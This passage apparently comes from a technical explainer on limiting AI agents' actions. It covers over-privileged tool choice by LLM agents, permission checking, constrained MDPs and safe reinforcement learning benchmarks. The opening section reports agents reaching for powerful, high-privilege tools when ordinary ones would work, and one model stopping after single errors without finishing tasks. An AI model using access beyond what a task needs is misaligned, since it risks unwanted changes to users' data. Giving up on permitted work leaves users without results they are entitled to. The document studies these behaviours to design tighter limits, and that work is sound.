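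Parkinson and colleagues tested whether better information would help. They reran Yang and colleagues' scenarios on eight models and added a label to each tool with its type of access and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. In other runs, they instructed the model to use the minimum necessary permissions and to retry at the same level after an error. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, as percentages of scenarios:

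| Information in the prompt | Powerful tool before trying all ordinary ones | Powerful tool at any point | Task completed without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4 | 77.2 | 18.8 |
| Labels | 19.1 | 73.0 | 21.5 |
| Instruction | 9.9 | 53.5 | 39.5 |
| Both | 2.9 | 39.3 | 51.1 |

The labels halved the rate in the first column but mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. Agents often tried each ordinary tool once and then switched to a powerful one, although any ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. The instruction explicitly recommended retrying, which may be why it helped more. Labels with irrelevant information, such as response times, did not lower the rate for any model.

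An agent can also have a low rate of over-privileged choices because it gives up early. Without labels or the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool at any point in only 7.9% of scenarios, but it completed only 19.9%. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. Stopping this way counts as a failure on the benchmark, though many users would prefer it to an unnecessary change in a database.

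Newer models may choose tools differently, but a prompt still leaves every tool available. A designer who cannot accept even occasional use of a powerful tool has to remove it or block calls to it.

### The specified and the actual action set

The specified action set contains the actions the designer means to permit, and the actual action set contains those the running system would carry out. If the actual set is larger, a guarantee that covers only the specified set can fail. If it is smaller, the agent may achieve less than the designer intended.

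A short list of tools can still allow a wide range of actions. A browser agent may have tools only for clicking and typing, yet be able to do almost anything the user could do on a website. Christodorescu and colleagues therefore argue that rules about clicks are of little use, and that it is better to check the requests the browser sends to websites, which show what each click would do. What a check can cover also depends on where it runs. Progent can run as a separate program between the agent and its tools, but it then cannot check tools built into the agent. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic disclosed cases in which test environments had permitted more than their designers intended.

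An ordinary test run reveals only the allowed calls that the agent happened to use. Sharma and colleagues therefore gave each system calls that the agent had not attempted and recorded which ones it allowed. They generated 3,551 different calls for the 97 AgentDojo tasks and labelled each by whether the task needed it. They weighted the unnecessary calls by potential harm, from 1 for reading the user's own data to 27 for an irreversible action involving money or other people. The weighted share of unnecessary calls that a system allows measures its excess privilege.

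Allowing only the tools each task needed, with no limits on their arguments, left 35.5% of this privilege open. Progent left 10.3% open and AC4A left 11.1%, a difference well within the margin of error, but agents completed far more tasks under Progent. In the rent task, Progent allowed the correct change to payment 7 but would also have allowed the agent to set the rent to zero.

Much of this excess was avoidable. Rules that Sharma and colleagues wrote from the known solutions left only 0.2% open while allowing 91% of the necessary calls. A real system doesn't have the solutions in advance, but it can tighten its rules as it learns more about the task. When the researchers stopped Progent from updating its first policy, the open share rose from 10.3% to 16.1%, while the share of necessary calls it allowed hardly changed.

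## Limits on expected cost

A constrained MDP limits a policy's average total cost, so an agent may take a risky action in one situation if it takes few enough risks elsewhere. By contrast, a program that checks each tool call decides only whether that call is acceptable. Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is the standard account of the theory of constrained MDPs.

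Let c(s, a) be the cost of taking action a in state s, and let d be the limit on the expected discounted total cost. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. For the delivery robot, a fast morning has an expected cost of 0.2 crashes. Suppose the owner sets the limit at 0.5, a quarter of the total for the always-fast policy.

### Turning the problem into a linear programme

With the Bellman equation, the designer can choose the best action in each state separately, but a cost limit links the states, because expected cost incurred in one reduces how much is allowed in the others. The usual solution is to solve for the occupancy measure x(s, a) instead of action probabilities. The occupancy measure is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The value of a policy is the sum of x(s, a) · R(s, a) over all states and actions, and its expected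 cost is the sum of x(s, a) · c(s, a).

The numbers must also be consistent with how the agent moves around. For every state s′,

Σ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s, a)

where μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The first sum runs over actions and the second over states and actions. The left side counts visits to s′, and the right side counts starts there plus arrivals from the previous step. Any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations are the occupancy measure of some policy. The value, the cost and the equations are all linear in x, so the whole problem is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently. Dividing x(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability of taking action a there.

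The robot has one state, so the equation reduces to total = 1 + 0.9 × total, where the total is the discounted number of fast and slow mornings. The total is therefore 10. The limit requires 0.2 times the discounted number of fast mornings to be at most 0.5. The best solution has 2.5 discounted fast mornings and 7.5 slow ones, for a value of 2.5 × 10 + 7.5 × 6 = 70. The robot achieves this by taking the fast route with probability 0.25 every morning.

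A policy with memory cannot do better than a memoryless one. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) explains that every policy, however complicated, has an occupancy measure, and that the same division turns this measure into a memoryless policy with the same value and cost. For example, a robot that goes fast only on mornings 1, 2 and 6 has 1 + 0.9 + 0.59 = 2.49 discounted fast mornings, the same total as a robot that goes fast with probability 0.249 every morning.

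### Why the best policy may have to randomise

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that makes the same choice every time the agent is in a given state. The robot has only two such policies. Always going fast breaks the limit, and always going slow is worth 60, which is 10 less than the robot can get by randomising. Going fast only on mornings 1, 2 and 6 is worth 69.96 and needs no randomness, but the robot has to keep track of the date.

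Larger problems usually need little randomness. Suppose a dispatcher sends a robot to one of three warehouses with equal probability, and each warehouse has a shortcut.

| Warehouse | Extra reward from the shortcut | Crash risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1% |
| B | 10 | 2% |
| C | 12 | 3% |

The robot's crash risk, averaged over the three warehouses, must not exceed 5/3%, so its risks can add up to at most 5%. If the robot doesn't randomise, its best plan is to take the shortcuts in B and C, for a combined extra reward of 22. It can raise this to 24 by always taking the shortcuts in A and B and taking the one in C two-thirds of the time. It randomises only in C because always taking that shortcut as well would exceed the risk limit.

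With n cost limits, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states. This is because a linear programme that has an optimal solution has one with no more non-zero unknowns than constraints. Here the constraints are one equation per state plus the n limits. Every state the agent visits needs at least one action, which leaves at most n extra actions. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves the same bound for limits on long-run average cost.

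### The multiplier as a price

Replacing one slow morning with a fast one increases the robot's reward by 4 and adds 0.2 expected crashes. Each additional expected crash that the owner permits therefore increases the reward by 4/0.2 = 20, which is the Lagrange multiplier of the limit.

The best achievable value is 60 when the limit d is 0. It rises as 60 + 20d until it reaches 100 at d = 2, then stays there because the robot is already going fast every morning and a looser limit doesn't help. The multiplier is the slope of the best achievable value plotted against d, so it is 20 below d = 2 and 0 above it.

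A designer can compare the multiplier with the actual cost of a crash. If each crash costs the owner 30, as in the earlier example, the owner should set the limit to zero, because the robot gains only 20 per crash. If a crash costs 5, the owner should loosen the limit to 2.

The slope usually falls in several stages. Suppose the robot also has a middle route that earns 9 with a crash probability of 0.1. Moving from slow to middle adds 3 in earnings and 0.1 expected crashes, or 30 per crash, while moving from middle to fast adds 1 in earnings and 0.1 expected crashes, or 10 per crash. The first crash the owner permits is therefore worth 30 and the second only 10. At a limit of exactly 1, the robot takes the middle route every day without randomising.

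### When a penalty gives the same value as a limit

Designers often prefer to subtract a penalty for each unit of cost, because the result is an ordinary MDP. With a penalty of λ, the best penalised value is

D(λ) = max over policies π of [ V(π) − λ · (C(π) − d) ]

where C(π) is the expected cost. D(λ) is never below the best value under the limit. A policy that respects the limit has C(π) ≤ d, so the term after the minus sign cannot reduce its score. The smallest D(λ) over all penalties λ ≥ 0 is therefore an upper bound on what the constrained agent can achieve. The distance between this bound and the true optimum is the duality gap.

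For the robot with a limit of 0.5, D(λ) is 100 − 1.5λ for penalties up to 20 and 60 + 0.5λ for larger ones. It is lowest at λ = 20, where it equals 70. The linear programme gives the same value, so the gap is zero.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the gap is always zero under three conditions:

- The rewards and costs are bounded.
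- At least one policy stays strictly inside every limit, which is known as Slater's condition. Always-slow does so for the robot, with a safety margin of 0.5.
- The search covers every randomised policy.

For finitely many states and actions, the result follows from the standard duality theorem for linear programmes, as *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) sets out. Paternain and colleagues extend it to continuous states and actions. Their proof averages the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits. This average is the occupancy measure of a third policy, whose value and cost are both halfway between those of the first two. The graph of the best value against the limit therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points. Together with Slater's condition, this is enough to close the duality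 gap.

Without the third condition, there can be a gap. If the robot has to make the same choice every morning, its best value under the limit falls to 60, but the lowest D(λ) is still 70. A neural network cannot represent every policy exactly either. Paternain and colleagues show that the gap is small if the network can approximate every policy closely, though the error may grow as the discount factor approaches 1.

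The theorem also depends on the cost being an expected total. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the duality gap can be positive, even under Slater's condition, when the limit applies to the highest cost along the agent's path. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives another counterexample, in which the transition probabilities are uncertain and the policy must meet the limit in the worst case.

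### Why the right penalty may not give the right policy

A zero gap means the penalised problem has the correct value, but solving it may still produce the wrong policy. At a penalty of 20 per crash, a fast morning scores 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6, the same as a slow one. Every policy is then optimal, including always-fast, which has four times the permitted number of crashes. At a penalty of 19 the only optimal policy is always-fast, and at 21 it is always-slow. No penalty makes going fast one morning in four the only optimal policy.

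Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in a simple monitoring task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at a base. From the base it must go to one of the regions. From a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability is optimal and divides the agent's time equally among the three places.

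To replace the requirements with rewards, the designer gives the agent a reward of 1 for each step at the base and chooses a reward for each region. If both regions' rewards are less than 1, the agent spends half its time at the base. If one region's reward is greater than 1 and greater than the other region's, the agent stays in that region forever. The policy that is optimal under the requirements earns the maximum reward only when the reward is 1 in all three places, and then every other policy earns the maximum too.

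Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by making the multipliers part of the state. During training, the agent learns the best policy for every setting of the multipliers. After deployment, a simple rule raises a multiplier when the agent falls short of a requirement and lowers it when the agent exceeds it. The agent keeps switching between policies, none of which meets the requirements alone. They prove that the agent's long-run averages meet the requirements with probability 1, and that its average reward is nearly optimal if the multipliers change in small steps.

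Suppose the robot's limit is a long-run average of 0.05 crashes per morning. The multiplier rises by 0.95 after a morning with a crash and falls by 0.05 after one without, but never below zero. The robot goes fast when the multiplier is below 20 and slow when it is above. A fast morning raises the multiplier by 0.15 on average and a slow one lowers it by 0.05, so it stays level on average when one morning in four is fast. But if the multiplier starts at zero, the robot goes fast for about 130 mornings and crashes about 26 times before it first slows down. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the number of early crashes depends heavily on the starting value.

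Another solution is to average several policies. The robot could choose once, at the start, to go fast forever with probability 0.25 or slow forever with probability 0.75. Its expected reward is 70 and its expected cost is 0.5, exactly as required. However, a quarter of robots that follow this plan go fast every day. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object to such mixtures for this reason and because storing all the policies takes a lot of memory.

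Some methods instead add a small bonus for randomness to the reward, which gives each penalty a single best policy. With a bonus of 0.1 times the entropy of the robot's choice, a penalty of about 20.55 makes the robot go fast with probability 0.25. In larger problems the bonus can distort the policy slightly, so a designer wants to keep it small.

### Can a single reward express a limit?

These examples bear on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. Szepesvári argues that constrained MDPs conflict with a narrow reading of it. With the same states and actions, any single reward has an optimal policy that does not randomise. If every policy that does not randomise is suboptimal under the limit, then maximising a single reward cannot be enough to solve the constrained problem.

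*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out which preferences a single reward can express. These preferences must satisfy several axioms, including the independence axiom of expected utility theory. This axiom says that if someone prefers A to B, mixing both with the same third option in the same proportions must not reverse the preference. The paper shows that preferences that include a cost limit can violate this axiom.

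A single morning with a crash limit of 0.05 illustrates this. The fast route has a crash probability of 0.2, which exceeds the limit, so the owner prefers the slow route. Suppose each route is now mixed with the slow route, with the original route taken with probability one quarter. The fast route's mixture has a crash probability of exactly 0.05 and an expected reward of 7. The slow route's mixture is still just the slow route, which earns 6. The owner now prefers the mixture that contains the fast route, so the preference has reversed.

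Whether this counts against the hypothesis or against the limit depends on why the limit exists. An owner who knows that every crash costs a fixed amount has preferences that satisfy the axiom, and should use that amount as the penalty. That owner would never strictly prefer the robot to go fast one morning in four, because this mixture is optimal only if a crash costs exactly 20, and then every policy is equally good. A limit makes more sense when a regulator has set a maximum crash rate, or when nobody can agree on how large the penalty for a crash should be.

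### What an expected total can hide

A robot that goes slow for the first 14 mornings and fast on every later one has 2 × 0.9¹⁴ = 0.46 expected discounted crashes, so it meets the limit of 0.5. Its value of 69.2 is nearly optimal. But from the fifteenth morning onwards, it crashes as often as a robot that always goes fast. The limit permits this because it discounts crashes from the first day, so later crashes count less.

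The warehouse robot shows a similar effect without any discounting. When it arrives in C, it takes an average risk of 2%, above the limit of 5/3%, because low risks in A offset it. If the owner applied the same limit to a robot that always started in C, that robot would have to use the shortcut less often. Ordinary MDPs do not have this problem because they satisfy Bellman's principle of optimality, which means the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal for an agent that starts from any state the plan reaches. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that limits on expected quantities can produce a unique optimal policy that violates the principle, while limits on each path do not.

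*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) proposes a stricter condition, which is that after every history that can occur, the expected cost from then on must stay below a limit for the current state. For the delivery robot, this rules out the plan that switches to going fast after 14 mornings, but it still allows going fast with probability 0.25 every day, so the optimal value is still 70.

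In other problems the stricter condition lowers the value, and the agent may need memory. In one example, an agent starts in one of two states with equal probability and then moves to a shared third state, where it can earn a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. The cost limit there is 0 if the agent came from the first state and 1 if it came from the second. An agent that remembers where it started can take the reward half the time, while one that forgets must always refuse it.

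### Limits on what actually happens

An owner who can afford to repair one crash may care less about the average number of crashes than about the chance of a second one. A chance constraint limits the probability that the total cost exceeds a budget, an almost-sure constraint requires that it never does, and an anytime constraint requires the running total to stay within the budget at every step. If costs cannot be negative, the almost-sure and anytime constraints are equivalent. They differ for a vehicle that can recharge, because its net energy use may be within the budget at the end of a trip even though its battery would have run out halfway.

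To compare these limits, suppose the robot works for ten mornings and remembers its crashes, and that rewards are not discounted. The table shows the highest expected reward under each limit.

| Limit | Best expected reward | Chance of more than one crash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 62% |
| At most 1 expected crash in total | 80 | 26% if it goes fast with probability 0.5 each morning |
| At most a 5% chance of more than one crash | 80.4 | 5% |
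| Never more than one crash | 77.9 | 0% |
| No crashes | 60 | 0% |

The robot earns only 2.1 less reward under the rule against a second crash than under the limit on the average number of crashes. Under the rule, it takes the fast route until its first crash and the slow route afterwards, so it has about 4.5 fast mornings on average. If it couldn't remember its crashes, it could risk the fast route on only one morning, and its reward would be 64. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) proves that an agent under an anytime constraint can act optimally without randomising if it remembers its cumulative cost.

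The chance constraint allows slightly more reward than the limit on the average, but the best policy under it is strange. After a crash on the first morning, the robot goes fast again on the second. If it crashes again, it goes fast on all the remaining mornings, because once the total is over the budget, more crashes don't affect whether the constraint is met. An owner who cares about the third and fourth crashes would need to limit those too.

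A designer can also enforce a chance constraint by setting a tighter limit on the average. By Markov's inequality, the chance of two or more crashes is at most half the expected number of crashes, so a limit of 0.1 expected crashes keeps that chance at or below 5%. The best reward under that limit is only 62, because the inequality allows for the worst possible distribution of crashes.

Limits can also apply to each step separately. If the crash probability on any morning must be at most 0.1, the robot goes fast with probability 0.5 every morning and earns 80. A limit of zero has the same effect as removing the fast route.

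### How hard the best policy is to find

A limit on expected cost is the easiest kind to handle because expected cost depends only on the occupancy measure. The occupancy measure is not enough to check a chance constraint, which depends on the whole path. Over ten mornings, a robot that tosses a coin each day to choose between going fast and going slow has the same occupancy measure as one that tosses a coin once and keeps the same speed throughout. Both average one crash, but the chance of more than one is 26% for the first robot and 31% for the second. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, identify this dependence on the whole path as the main source of difficulty.

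Adding information to the state can restore the simpler form. If the robot's state includes the number of crashes so far, the designer can assign a cost of 1 to the second crash and limit the expected total cost to 0.05. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) uses an enlarged state in a similar way to turn a probability constraint on a whole path into an expected-cost constraint. However, the added information can make the state space much larger. Ten mornings allow only eleven possible crash counts, but thirty yes-or-no choices can produce more than a billion different total costs if every action has a different cost.

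This growth is sometimes unavoidable. According to *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025), finding an optimal policy is NP-hard for chance, almost-sure and anytime constraints, even when the agent may randomise. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

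Even under a limit on expected cost, finding the best policy is NP-hard if the agent may not randomise. In the warehouse example, a robot that may not randomise has to choose the set of shortcuts that earns the most reward while keeping total risk within the limit. This is the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. Checking every set is easy with three warehouses, but a hundred warehouses give more than 10³⁰ sets. A robot that may randomise can take the shortcuts with the most reward per unit of risk until it reaches the limit.

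Even finding out whether an acceptable policy exists can be hard. Szepesvári shows this with a map of N cities linked by one-way roads. An agent gets a reward of 1 each time it leaves its home city. If it never randomises and returns home every m steps, its discounted total is 1/(1 − γᵐ). An upper and a lower limit can together force this total to equal 1/(1 − γᴺ), so the agent must return home every N steps. To do that, it must visit every city once, and deciding whether a map allows such a tour is NP-hard. An agent that may randomise could reach the same total by mixing shorter and longer loops.

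Designers still have good reasons to avoid randomness. Szepesvári points out that randomness makes decisions harder to explain and makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for them. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. The paper presents an efficient algorithm that finds a nearly optimal deterministic policy that stays within the limit, provided there is a single expected-cost, almost-sure or anytime constraint. For chance constraints, or for two or more constraints of the other types, no efficient algorithm can do this unless P = NP.

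If small violations are allowed, McMahan's 2025 algorithm can handle any fixed number of constraints, including chance constraints and mixtures of types. In problems with finitely many states, its policy has at least the optimal value and exceeds each limit by at most a small amount the designer chooses. For a chance constraint, the policy may exceed both the budget and the permitted probability by such an amount. A designer with a hard physical limit, such as a fuel tank's capacity, can run the algorithm with a slightly lower limit and accept some loss of value.

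Under Gan and Mandal's stricter condition, allowing a policy to use memory makes the problem easier, whereas it usually makes it harder. Finding even a nearly optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard, but an efficient algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with memory, again with small violations. The agent stores only two numbers rather than its whole history. These are the reward and the cost that it still has to achieve, and it updates them at each step.

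In many physical systems, an agent does not need to randomise. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) proves that deterministic policies can achieve everything randomised ones can if states are continuous and no single state ever has positive probability. The duality gap is then also zero. The delivery robot could use the exact temperature each morning in place of a coin, provided that the temperature does not affect the risk of a crash and varies independently from day to day. If the robot goes fast only when the temperature is below its 25th percentile, it earns 70 without randomising.

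## Training an agent under a cost limit

The linear programme for a constrained MDP needs a list of every state and transition probability. Nobody can write these down for a walking robot whose state includes dozens of joint positions and speeds. Engineers instead train a neural network on sampled episodes and try to enforce the cost limit as the network learns.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

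The most common approach is primal-dual training, which searches for the policy and the multiplier λ together by alternating two steps.

1. The program adjusts the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost.
2. It measures the average cost C of recent episodes and replaces λ with max(0, λ + η(C − d)), where d is the cost limit and η is a learning rate.

The multiplier rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy is within it. *Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation for the SafePO software library, gives an example with a limit of 25, a starting multiplier of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.035. If episodes cost 50 on average, the rule above raises the multiplier to 0.001 + 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.876. According to *Lagrangian Methods* in the documentation for OmniSafe, a similar library, a high starting multiplier or learning rate can leave the agent with little reward,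 while low values can lead it to exceed the limit.

Training may not settle even with a good starting multiplier. With a limit of 0.5 expected crashes, the delivery robot should go fast with probability 0.25, and the correct multiplier λ is 20. Suppose training starts with that multiplier but a probability of 0.45. Each update first raises λ by 10 times the amount by which expected crashes exceed the limit. It then adds 0.01 × (40 − 2λ) to the probability, where 40 − 2λ is the slope of the penalised value.

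| Update | Multiplier | Probability of going fast | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 24.0 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 26.4 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 23.6 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 15.6 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 13.5 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 16.9 | 0.46 | 0.92 |

The robot is back within the limit after two updates, but by then the multiplier is 26.4, so the robot keeps slowing down. The multiplier then falls too far, and the robot speeds up past the limit again. This cycle repeats about every ten updates and never dies out. The probability averages about 0.25 over a cycle, but stopping training after update 4 gives a robot worth only 61.8, and stopping after update 9 gives one with almost twice the permitted crashes.

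*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) treats this as a control problem, like keeping a room at a set temperature. The usual rule is integral control, in which the multiplier depends on the sum of past excesses and so stays high after the excess is gone. PID control adds a term proportional to the present excess and another that responds to rising cost. If the multiplier also includes 20 times the present excess, the robot's probability of going fast moves from 0.45 to 0.21, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24, then settles at 0.25.

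The benefit of PID control is less certain with neural networks. In the *Saute RL* (2022) experiments, it performed about as well as the usual rule, even after considerable tuning. *LOCU* (2026) reports that with several cost limits at once, only a narrow range of PID settings kept costs reasonably stable near the limits.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduces CPO, a method meant to keep every policy during training within the cost limit or close to it. CPO considers only policies whose KL divergence from the current policy, averaged over states, is at most δ. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the policies that meet this bound form the trust region. Within the trust region, CPO picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those with an estimated cost of at most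 d.

The estimates use data from the current policy. They account for the new policy's different actions, but assume that it visits the same states as before. A robot that starts turning left more often may reach a corridor full of hazards that the old policy rarely entered. Achiam and colleagues prove that if the current policy and the new one are related by this update, the new policy's cost is at most

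d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from taking one action from the new policy and then returning to the old one. A similar formula limits how much reward can fall in one update.

This guarantee can be very weak. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by up to 140. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted total above 100, so the guarantee rules out nothing. Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update that keeps every later policy within the limit if the first one is, but its steps may be too small to be practical.

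A neural network adds another source of error, because even the approximate problem would take too much computation to solve exactly. As *TRC* (2023) describes, CPO replaces the reward and cost estimates with straight-line approximations in the network's parameters, and the divergence with a quadratic one. Suppose a single parameter θ sets the delivery robot's probability of going fast to 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = −2, the expected cost is 0.24 and rises by 0.21 per unit of θ, so under a straight-line approximation θ can increase by 1.25 before the cost reaches the limit of 0.5. But the cost curve gets steeper over that step, so the actual cost at the end of it is 0.64. A small trust region reduces this error by limiting the size of the step.

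CPO often exceeds the limit in practice. In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) trained it on eight simulated robot tasks with a limit of 25, and its average cost was above the limit on six of them. They note that CPO might have needed longer training.

### Putting the remaining allowance in the state

CPO and primal-dual training limit average cost, and their policies usually do not receive the cost already incurred in the episode as an input. *Saute RL* adds the remaining cost allowance to the state. The allowance shrinks whenever the agent incurs a cost, and once it is negative the agent receives a fixed penalty instead of its usual reward. The result is an ordinary MDP, so a standard algorithm can solve it without a multiplier.

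The penalty has to be large enough to deter the agent from risking going over the limit. Suppose the delivery robot may crash at most once in ten mornings and has already crashed once before the last morning. If a second crash replaces that morning's reward with −1, going fast has an expected reward of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 = 7.8, compared with 6 for going slow, so the robot goes fast. It goes slow only if the reward for a second crash is below −10.

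On a task in which a simulated car drives to goals past hazards, *Saute RL* reports these results, measured during training:

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Cost exceeded in 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.96 | 19.9 | 68 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.2 | 0 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.8 | 73 |
| Primal-dual | 2.91 | 16.7 | 64 |
| Primal-dual with PID | 2.91 | 13.7 | 83 |

Sauté earned 5% less reward and almost eliminated the cost. In *SHAPO* (2026), it also had the lowest cost rate of four standard methods on a similar task. Sauté cannot be used in the same way with a limit of zero, because there is no allowance to track.

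### Keeping up the pressure after the limit is met

Liu and colleagues attribute the oscillation in primal-dual training partly to a multiplier that falls as soon as the policy is within the limit. Their method, SGPC, keeps this multiplier and adds a second one. During each update, the program does the following for a batch of past states:

1. A critic predicts the total cost that would follow the policy's action.
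2. If the prediction exceeds the limit, the program tries a few dozen or fewer small random changes to the action. It picks the one with the best balance between a lower predicted excess and a small change.
3. Training pulls the policy towards the changed action. The second multiplier sets the strength of this pull, and it grows whenever the program finds a better action but never falls.

If the policy later exceeds the limit again, the pull returns to full strength. The agent always executes its own action, so SGPC changes only how the policy learns.

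Liu and colleagues tested SGPC at three cost limits, which is more informative than the usual single limit. They trained each method five times with different random seeds on Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, and ran 100 test episodes per seed. SGPC and the first two methods below each had two versions, built on different standard algorithms. CVPO combines a trust region with convex optimisation. The table shows how often the average cost exceeded the limit.

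| Method | Limit 25, eight tasks | Limit 15, four tasks | Limit 5, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual | 7 of 16 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Primal-dual with PID | 5 of 16 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| CVPO | 1 of 8 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| SGPC | 0 of 16 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

SGPC sometimes gave up reward by staying well below the limit. On the car task with a limit of 25, one version earned a reward of 31.8 at a cost of 13.0, while the matching primal-dual method earned 34.8 at a cost of 25.9. On a walking task with a speed limit, however, the same version earned 2,831 at a cost of 1.5, while the primal-dual method earned 921 at a cost of 27.1. SGPC's developers made these comparisons, and other methods might do better with more tuning or longer training.

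### From Safety Gym to CRAX

Most current benchmarks descend from Safety Gym, which Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei of OpenAI released in 2019. Its simulated robots reached goals, pressed buttons or pushed boxes while avoiding hazards, and the software recorded reward and cost separately. Simple primal-dual methods performed well against CPO in the original tests. Researchers could set the cost limit to suit the task. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* used a limit of 25 for a simple robot reaching goals and 200 for a four-legged robot pressing buttons. Safety-Gymnasium followed in 2023.

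In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) present a much faster benchmark with eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. The undiscounted total cost of an episode should average less than 25. They trained seven constrained methods and ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, for 500 million steps with ten seeds each. FOCOPS, like CPO, limits how far each update can change the policy. These are the average reward and cost at the easiest level for PPO and four of the constrained methods.

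| Task | PPO, no constraint | Primal-dual PPO | With PID | Sauté | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals past hazards | 36.6 / 100 | 34.3 / 24.9 | 34.0 / 24.9 | 33.9 / 94.0 | 37.2 / 25.1 |
| Push a block to a goal | 64.5 / 228 | 26.6 / 17.6 | 17.2 / 19.9 | 41.7 / 244 | 64.3 / 24.4 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 127 / 45.0 | 89.9 / 25.3 | 90.5 / 21.8 | 120 / 46.0 | 88.7 / 32.5 |
| Reach a target with an arm | 206 / 84.8 | 100 / 23.9 | 89.4 / 23.4 | 177 / 6.2 | 149 / 24.6 |
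| Run under a speed limit | 5,376 / 1,153 | 2,443 / 12.0 | 2,416 / 14.3 | 2,867 / 481 | 228 / 3.1 |
| Move under a low ceiling | 5,230 / 20.2 | 2,793 / 6.4 | 3,717 / 7.6 | 4,848 / 17.3 | 2,564 / 6.4 |
| Step between hazards | 8,262 / 15.0 | 8,974 / 16.6 | 4,633 / 12.6 | 9,095 / 17.7 | 877 / 6.2 |
| Walk on four of six feet | 16.8 / 59.5 | 15.5 / 9.6 | 15.4 / 12.4 | 11.7 / 49.8 | 0.4 / 1.6 |

No method is best on every task. FOCOPS matched PPO's reward on the block task with about a tenth of PPO's cost, but it barely learned to walk on four legs.

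Sauté did far worse at controlling costs than in the earlier studies, and its settings seem to be the main reason. Tomilin and colleagues used a penalty of −1 and discounted the allowance at 0.99. With a penalty of −20, the average cost on the goal task fell from 93.6 to 12.2, but the reward fell from 34.6 to −11.2. When they changed the discount to 0.999 instead, the agent incurred almost no cost but earned almost no reward. Sauté therefore needs careful tuning even though it doesn't require a learned multiplier.

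### How often agents miss the limit

Primal-dual PPO had an average cost below the limit of 25 in 96% of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, compared with 83% for FOCOPS, 79% for the PID version and 25% for Sauté. The PID version's average cost was never more than 1.5 above the limit, as expected of a method that aims for the limit itself. Sauté's average cost reached 294 on the hardest block task.

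An average can also hide bad episodes. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports results for individual episodes of primal-dual PPO on another task with a simulated car. Only 20.8% of episodes exceeded the limit, but most of those (13.2% of all episodes) exceeded four times the limit.

Results also vary widely between seeds. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, a running robot incurred a cost of 1 for each step over a speed limit, in episodes of 1,000 steps. Training with a primal-dual method gave an average cost of 195, with a standard deviation of 389. These figures are almost exactly what would result if the robots from four of the five seeds obeyed the limit and the fifth broke it at nearly every step. An engineer who trained only one robot could easily have missed the problem.

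Tomilin and colleagues measured how many random seeds a reliable comparison needs. With two seeds, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% either side of the average. This fell to 40% with three seeds and 22% with five, after which extra seeds narrowed the interval less. On two tasks, the first three seeds happened to give similar results, so the interval was narrower than with twenty. Many published comparisons use three to five seeds, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

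### Separating the price of a limit from the algorithm's shortfall

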